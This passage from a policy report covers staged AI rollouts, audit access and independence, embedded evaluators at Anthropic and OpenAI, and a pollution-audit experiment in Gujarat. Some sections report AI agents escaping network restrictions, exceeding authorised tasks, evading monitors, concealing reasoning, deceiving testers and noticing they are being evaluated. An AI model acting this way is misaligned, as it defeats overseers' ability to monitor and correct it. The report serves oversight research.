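These figures hold only if conversations are independent, the harm rate stays constant, the people in the stage resemble everyone else and harm is visible immediately. Conversations are often not independent. If each user has ten conversations that all succeed or all fail together, 3,000 conversations count as only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 100.

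Coordinated misuse breaks the assumption of a constant rate. Attackers may wait for the general release, and once they find a way around a system's safeguards, they can share it online. A harm that never occurred during the stage may then occur thousands of times the next day. Harmless conversations with ordinary users are almost no evidence against this risk, so the company has to pay skilled people to attack the system.

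A rollout stage will also miss harm that takes longer to develop than the stage lasts. If dependence on a chatbot takes six weeks to develop, a 15-day stage will contain no cases, however many people take part.

The share of cases noticed is also a guess unless the company measures it, for example by planting known failures and counting how many its monitors catch. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The share can also fall with a new model. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

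### What the plan should fix in advance

The company should write down the conditions for entering and leaving each stage before it has any results. For example, it might enter a stage only if monitoring works and someone with the power to stop the stage is on duty. It might leave the stage only after 15 days without a severe case, and only if the monitors have caught at least one in five planted failures. The plan should also state which result would end the rollout, because otherwise the company can keep extending a stage until the numbers look good.

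The person on duty needs authority to act alone. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. A reviewer should therefore ask how long it takes to go from a warning to a complete stop, and should see this measured in a drill.

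The company should also rehearse withdrawing the system from customers, both fully and partially. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Few companies would have planned for that order, but many could expect to withdraw a system from one country or remove one feature. A rehearsal would show whether customers' software still works with the replacement model.

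Companies can set thresholds before they know the ideal ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wants them to publish imperfect rules for managing risk and revise them often, much as they do with products. A rollout plan could also start with imperfect conditions, as long as the company revises them between launches and not during one.

Finally, the plan should list the steps that nobody can undo. These range from small ones, such as an agent sending an email, to very large ones, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or train it further for a new purpose.

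OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. In July 2025 it postponed the release for more safety tests, and Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) on 5 August. With open weights, no rollout stages follow the first public one, so the review has to consider the worst thing someone could later do with the model.

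OpenAI tried to imitate this by training gpt-oss-120b for misuse itself, to see whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones. For example, OpenAI ran extra checks on a test about laboratory protocols, found that an earlier version had overestimated models' performance, and retested all the models on a corrected one. The test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not yet beaten experts.

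The review clearly improved the evidence, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model and publishes the result.

METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR could therefore examine the tests but not check the results against those thresholds. METR suggests that developers at least give reviewers the concrete thresholds before running the tests, which is a modest request, especially for a release that no one can reverse.

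### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI knew a good deal about GPT-6 Astra's dangers when it released the model on 3 September. It had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, and its later tests confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme were to get the model first, with paying users and developers following "in the coming days".

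A few days of use by selected organisations can reveal common faults but is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. The limits on advanced cybersecurity work that remained after this first stage probably mattered more for safety than the stage itself. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task, and warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Outsiders could check parts of the decision. Besides the British institute, Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 50.6 per cent of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and the testing time was so short. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes pre-deployment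 evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but none of Astra.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its authorised tasks. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, and Mint describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

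This is evidence that a model's behaviour can stop a launch at OpenAI, even when the model is more useful. But the public learned of the results through the press, without the failure rates or the limit OpenAI applied. Astra had also exceeded its scope in some tests. An outsider would need that limit and both models' results to judge whether OpenAI treated the two consistently.

After shelving the release, OpenAI planned to train the model further and use it as a basis for new models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). On 17 November, seven weeks after the decision became public, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). A reviewer would ask whether the new model descends from the shelved one and how it performed on the tests that the shelved one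 had failed.

The government made the decision about Claude Fable 5, and did so only after the launch. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US and British officials, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a method that defeated them broadly.

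On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, in a letter that did not specify the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

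If Anthropic's account is right, the recall was a poor response to a minor weakness. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but it says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and also considered them very strong. Outsiders had difficulty checking the government's decision, much as they do with OpenAI's, because they could not compare the evidence with a published standard. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

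### The case for early, wide release

Developers have good reasons to release a model widely and soon. Real use reveals rare faults faster than any small rollout stage, and the results aren't distorted by the model detecting a test. Many people also benefit from the product in the meantime.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, adds a safety argument against delaying public launch. A system that automates AI research inside a company helps build its successor and so influences the successor's goals. If those goals are dangerous, a check just before the public launch comes too late. Delay also widens the gap between the systems a company uses and those everyone else knows about, so a small group holds the most capable AI, outside researchers cannot study it, and society has less time to prepare.

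The post's main example is Anthropic's Mythos. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026, and the public still did not have it four months later. The post recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use. It argues that giving access to selected partners would miss most of the benefit of public release, because it takes wide use to reveal a model's true abilities and make the public aware of them.

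The post is tentative. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Its main concern is that public access lets competitors speed up their own AI research, by using the model or by training on its answers. This is a current problem, since InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public system to reach the company's "High" level for the ability to accelerate AI development.

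The argument is convincing against a long delay that affects only the public, but much weaker against short stages with clear exit conditions, since 15 days at 1 per cent of traffic would add little to a four-month gap. It also doesn't justify publishing weights early, because the developer could no longer correct a mistake that wide use revealed. Ideally, according to the post, companies would release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. A company could do this in stages too, keeping the model out of its own research until the first public stage had ended.

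## How much access and time does an audit need, and what do auditors get now?

An auditor needs enough access to check a company's claim independently, and has to finish while the claim still describes the system in use. Checking one test score may take a few days and a connection to the model. Checking whether a company followed its own rules when it launched a system requires internal records, interviews with staff and probably months of work.

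In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside the company. Anthropic has given one team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has given four organisations narrower tasks and access, although its chief executive had promised to match Anthropic.

Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a team that spends six months with a public chatbot still cannot find out how the company chose its launch threshold, and three days is too short to read all the company's records. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice.

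### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use their AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception at the highest. The methods in the table are examples, and the duration for AAL-1 is that of the outside tests companies already allow.

| Level | Duration | Access | Possible methods | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
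|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Days to weeks | One system, and information the company provides | Testing the model, reading documents, questioning the company | Whether claims about that system hold, if the company's information is correct | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | More non-public information, about the company as well as its systems | Also interviewing staff, reading decision records, repeating some of the company's tests | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
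| AAL-3 | Untested | All relevant systems and processes | Also comparing records with raw logs across the company | The same, with few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Untested | Enough to expose hidden systems or false records | Checks that work even if the company is dishonest | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

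The level an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. For example, an auditor can compare the inventory of a system's integrations with the access keys the company has issued to the system. If the company supplies both lists, this is an AAL-1 check, and a connection missing from both will go unnoticed. At AAL-2, the auditor could read the live settings, ask engineers which connections they use, and include systems that only staff use. Ruling out a connection the company was deliberately hiding would take AAL-4. AAL-2 is probably enough for most reviews, since many dangerous connections are mistakes, like the open internet access in Irregular's test environments.

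An audit of a launch decision needs at least AAL-2. The auditor has to see dated records of the threshold and the results as the decision-makers saw them. The auditor also has to speak privately with staff who disagreed, because formal records can leave out a warning, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

When an audit checks a condition in the rollout plan, its timing matters more than its level. Suppose a company may widen access only after 15 days without a severe case, and only if its monitors have caught at least one in five planted failures. An AAL-1 auditor could check the arithmetic from the company's logs. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could also plant some failures and see whether the logs record them. At either level, the auditor has to be there during the 15 days and report before the company widens access, because an auditor who arrives a month later can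 find out that the company broke its rule but cannot prevent it.

### Releases come faster than audits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. A three-month audit that began on the day of the first release would have ended in early December, more than two weeks after the second release.

Suppose a company replaces its main model every R weeks, and an audit that starts on release day takes A weeks. The findings then describe the current model for this share of the time:

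(R − A) / R

If an audit takes longer than the time between releases, it never covers the current model. With 11 weeks between releases, the current model has a completed audit 73 per cent of the time if audits take three weeks, 27 per cent if they take eight weeks, and never if they take three months. An auditor can gain time by starting on an early checkpoint, but then has to confirm that the released version matches it. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not confirm this for GPT-5.5's safeguards.

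Competition also gives companies a reason to keep audits short. The lead on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, has changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change nearly twice during a three-month audit. This figure does not measure how long one company's system stays the same, but a company that expects to lose its lead within weeks will be reluctant to wait months for an auditor.

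The problem may also be getting worse. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a three-month audit now falls as far behind as a six-month audit did then. For its estimate, METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 midway through that period.

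### How an audit could keep up

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse only when the conditions they depend on change. Under that rule, an auditor who keeps access between releases would not have to start over each time.

| Finding | What it depends on | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of integrations is complete | Permissions and connected tools | A new connection or access key |
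| The monitors catch at least one in five planted failures | The model, the monitors and the kind of task | A new model or a change to the monitors |
| The company followed its launch rules in September | Past events only | New evidence about September |

When a new model arrives, the auditor can repeat the monitoring test and keep the finding about integrations if the connections haven't changed. If this update takes two weeks, the findings cover the current model 82 per cent of the time, even though the original audit took months. The finding about September remains true, but a new launch needs its own check.

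Some audit findings can go out of date even if nobody changes what the auditor examined. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. An auditor who has confirmed that a set of tests works well therefore has to check it again with each new model. OpenAI also found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing two models than for predicting how often one of them will misbehave.

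Serious incidents should also trigger a review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal. Companies would log every case in which an agent clearly acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

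The investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents had deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for causes in the training. This requires more than a company's report, because they need to run the same models and study the training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour at four companies, so it makes sense to reserve this much work for the worst cases.

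Slow changes may not trigger a review, which is a reason to also hold reviews regularly. METR designed its early 2026 pilot to be repeated periodically.

### What it costs the company, and what it leaves unchecked

A company that gives auditors standing access has to provide office space, equipment and a good deal of staff time, because employees must answer questions, find records and check drafts for confidential information. If a reopened finding holds up a launch, the delay may cost more than the access itself.

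An audit also creates a security risk for the company, because attackers can try to steal its secrets from the auditor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site and having an AI system summarise what the company cannot share directly.

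Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who rely on such tools should check a sample of the results by hand and report how many errors they find.

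Standing access also does little to ease the shortage of researchers. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers.

Even a well-staffed team needs to know what has changed. If the company decides which changes count as material, it can keep relying on an outdated finding by calling a large change small. The auditor should therefore receive automatic notice of every new model version, permission and filter setting, and decide which ones matter. If the notices come from the company's own software, the auditor still has to trust that software to report everything, so this arrangement would not reach AAL-4.

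### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they improve their models. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said that evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Altman said OpenAI would offer "employee-like access".

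Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that under one principle the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is reasonable for a flaw in a safeguard, which attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own launch rules, because the company can't undo that decision. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions.

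METR published its own conditions on 14 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

In a proposal for alignment assessments, also from October, METR described how outsiders could investigate the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do and broadly survey misaligned behaviour. Ideally, the outsiders would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Such an assessment would go further than testing a model shortly before release, because assessors could trace a problem to the training that may have caused it.

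### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

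Six METR employees now have an office and computers at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see its work.

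Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits to METR's team. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to an audit, but it also prevents METR from reading conversations in which a product may have harmed someone.

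These terms apply only to METR, since Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. Evaluators in the highest tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

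### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each organisation has a separate task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how the parties agree on scope and settle disputes, where the assessors work and when they can publish. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

Apollo Research has the most detailed one. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can accept one claim and reject another, much as an auditor could when examining a safety case.

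METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results). METR can choose its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI says the search may find failures that its own tests and monitors missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't yet agreed on its scope.

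Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model behaves. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work is therefore closer to the technical help that the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an audit.

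The table compares the five arrangements as CNA, Clubic, ITPro, thezvi and Mother Jones describe them. A dash means these accounts do not give the term.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Covert subversion by models, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of certain alignment tests |
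| Length | — | Four months | — | — | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 |
| Team | Six people | Six people | — | — | — |
| Systems and records | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents |
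| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; for others, OpenAI must be involved first | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | No publication of results about internal-only models |
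| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports | Some lessons from the work | — | — |
| Payment | None; METR accepts no payment for its work | — | — | None; METR accepts no payment for its work | — |

METR does receive model access and free usage from the companies it works with. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an "attestation", a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and gives readers some warning that a fact is missing. But when employees are Apollo's only source for a problem, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them.

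### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Many AI safety researchers objected that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

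Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the announcement as a retreat. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". The three may hold a grudge, but their main objection can be checked against the published terms, which let OpenAI limit which staff and records an assessor sees.

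Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and for having the right, in many cases, to approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, which supports the magazine's complaint about scope.

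The newsletter thezvi argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important criticism for a review of rollouts. It still welcomes the programme as valuable work by credible organisations that OpenAI invited voluntarily. Nathan Calvin, another critic quoted there, considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

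OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said it would share what it learns to help establish good practice. The company said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

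This reply has some merit. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a software connection, with access to the model's reasoning but not to its training. Now it can study checkpoints and transcripts from a training run that is still internal to the company. However, the lack of a standard does not explain the gap between OpenAI's terms and its promise. "Employee-like" is a fairly clear standard, and Anthropic accepted broader terms a month earlier, also without a common standard. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Those commitments are weaker than what Altman had promised.

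### Does Anthropic's arrangement do better?

Anthropic has come much closer to its own promise, but so far with only one evaluator, and six people may be too few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents, and thinks the number should grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more positive and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people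 had been asking for.

Krell's point applies to OpenAI too, but a narrow task needs fewer people. Six people working full-time for four months provide about 500 working days, which may be enough to reach a firm conclusion on Apollo's four claims. A team of the same size reviewing all of Anthropic will have to leave much of the company unexamined. METR should therefore state which parts it has not examined, so that readers do not assume it approved them.

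Anthropic's control over redactions is also a reason for caution. The terms of METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic allowed the company to redact any non-public information, and it withheld most of the key evidence. METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers cannot examine what was withheld to form their own.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

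In principle, the embedded team has better protection, because Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance. But Anthropic's October post gives training and compute as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the categories include these, readers could face similar gaps on the subjects Anthropic knows most about. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Someone outside management could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

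Few results are available yet from either programme. METR published three assessments of Anthropic between 20 October and 5 November. McCandlish says the study of research speed began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027 if they began on the day of the announcement. If OpenAI keeps releasing Astra versions at the pace of the last two, the next will come out around the end of January, so Apollo will have to specify which models its conclusions cover.

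### Could these assessors check a rollout?

At Anthropic, METR probably has enough access to check the integrations of internal systems, and its right to report on company practices should let it examine launch decisions. This puts the arrangement close to AAL-2. METR could also check most conditions for widening a release, for example by planting failures and seeing whether the monitors catch them. It could not search customers' conversations for missed cases, so it would have to rely on Anthropic's count. With only six people, METR will have to choose which of these checks to do.

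Apollo's work on internal use and detection at OpenAI may show whether the company's monitors would notice a certain kind of misbehaviour, which would help in judging a rollout condition based on those monitors. None of the four assessments currently covers the integrations of the products customers use, the conditions for moving from one rollout stage to the next, or launch decisions. However, OpenAI and Transluce intend their follow-on assessment in early 2027 to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

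## Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay and admit them?

Auditors can be only partly independent of the companies they audit. An auditor can turn down a company's money, but it still needs the company to give it access, and often to agree before it publishes. The best evidence on how much such ties matter comes from factories in India, where an experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported truthfully far more often and the worst polluters cut their emissions.

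### How an auditor comes to depend on a company

An auditor's most obvious tie to a company is the fee, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Banning payments that depend on the findings doesn't solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10. There are few leading AI developers, so a specialist firm would struggle to meet either limit without other kinds of client.

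An auditor may also sell other services to the company it audits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The firm earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

For an organisation that studies unreleased models, losing access may be worse than losing a fee. METR takes no payment from developers, yet its need for good relations with them affected some decisions in its early 2026 pilot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that financial independence is only part of the problem, because an auditor must also consider whether an unfavourable report will leave it without work.

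A company also has influence over an auditor if it can approve or redact the findings. OpenAI, for example, required approval of METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who expects this review may write more cautiously from the start.

Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest. Many experts have worked for a developer and still own shares in it, which they often cannot sell quickly while the company is private. Others may hope to work there later. The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case, because Boeing's own employees, whose pay and promotions the company controlled, did much of the certification.

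An auditor that refuses payment from the companies it audits no longer depends on their fees, but it still depends on them in other ways. It also needs another source of money, usually philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

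The old system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

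The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
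| Rechecks | None until a final round that auditors did not expect | A random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they had no clients among them to please. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the highest fee and the least accurate quarter received the lowest. Near the end of that year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

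In the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while rechecks showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

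Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Auditors in the new system did so for about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the particle readings reported in the new system were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the readings in its rechecks.

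Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

### Why the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports this as a 28 per cent reduction in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

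The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the old system contributed a lot to the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. However, they had good reason to believe the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was also most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where it found a plant above ten times the limit, compared with under 10 per cent where a plant was at less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

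The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can keep the money and still skip the measurements. If plants can choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecks. Assigning auditors achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped on its own.

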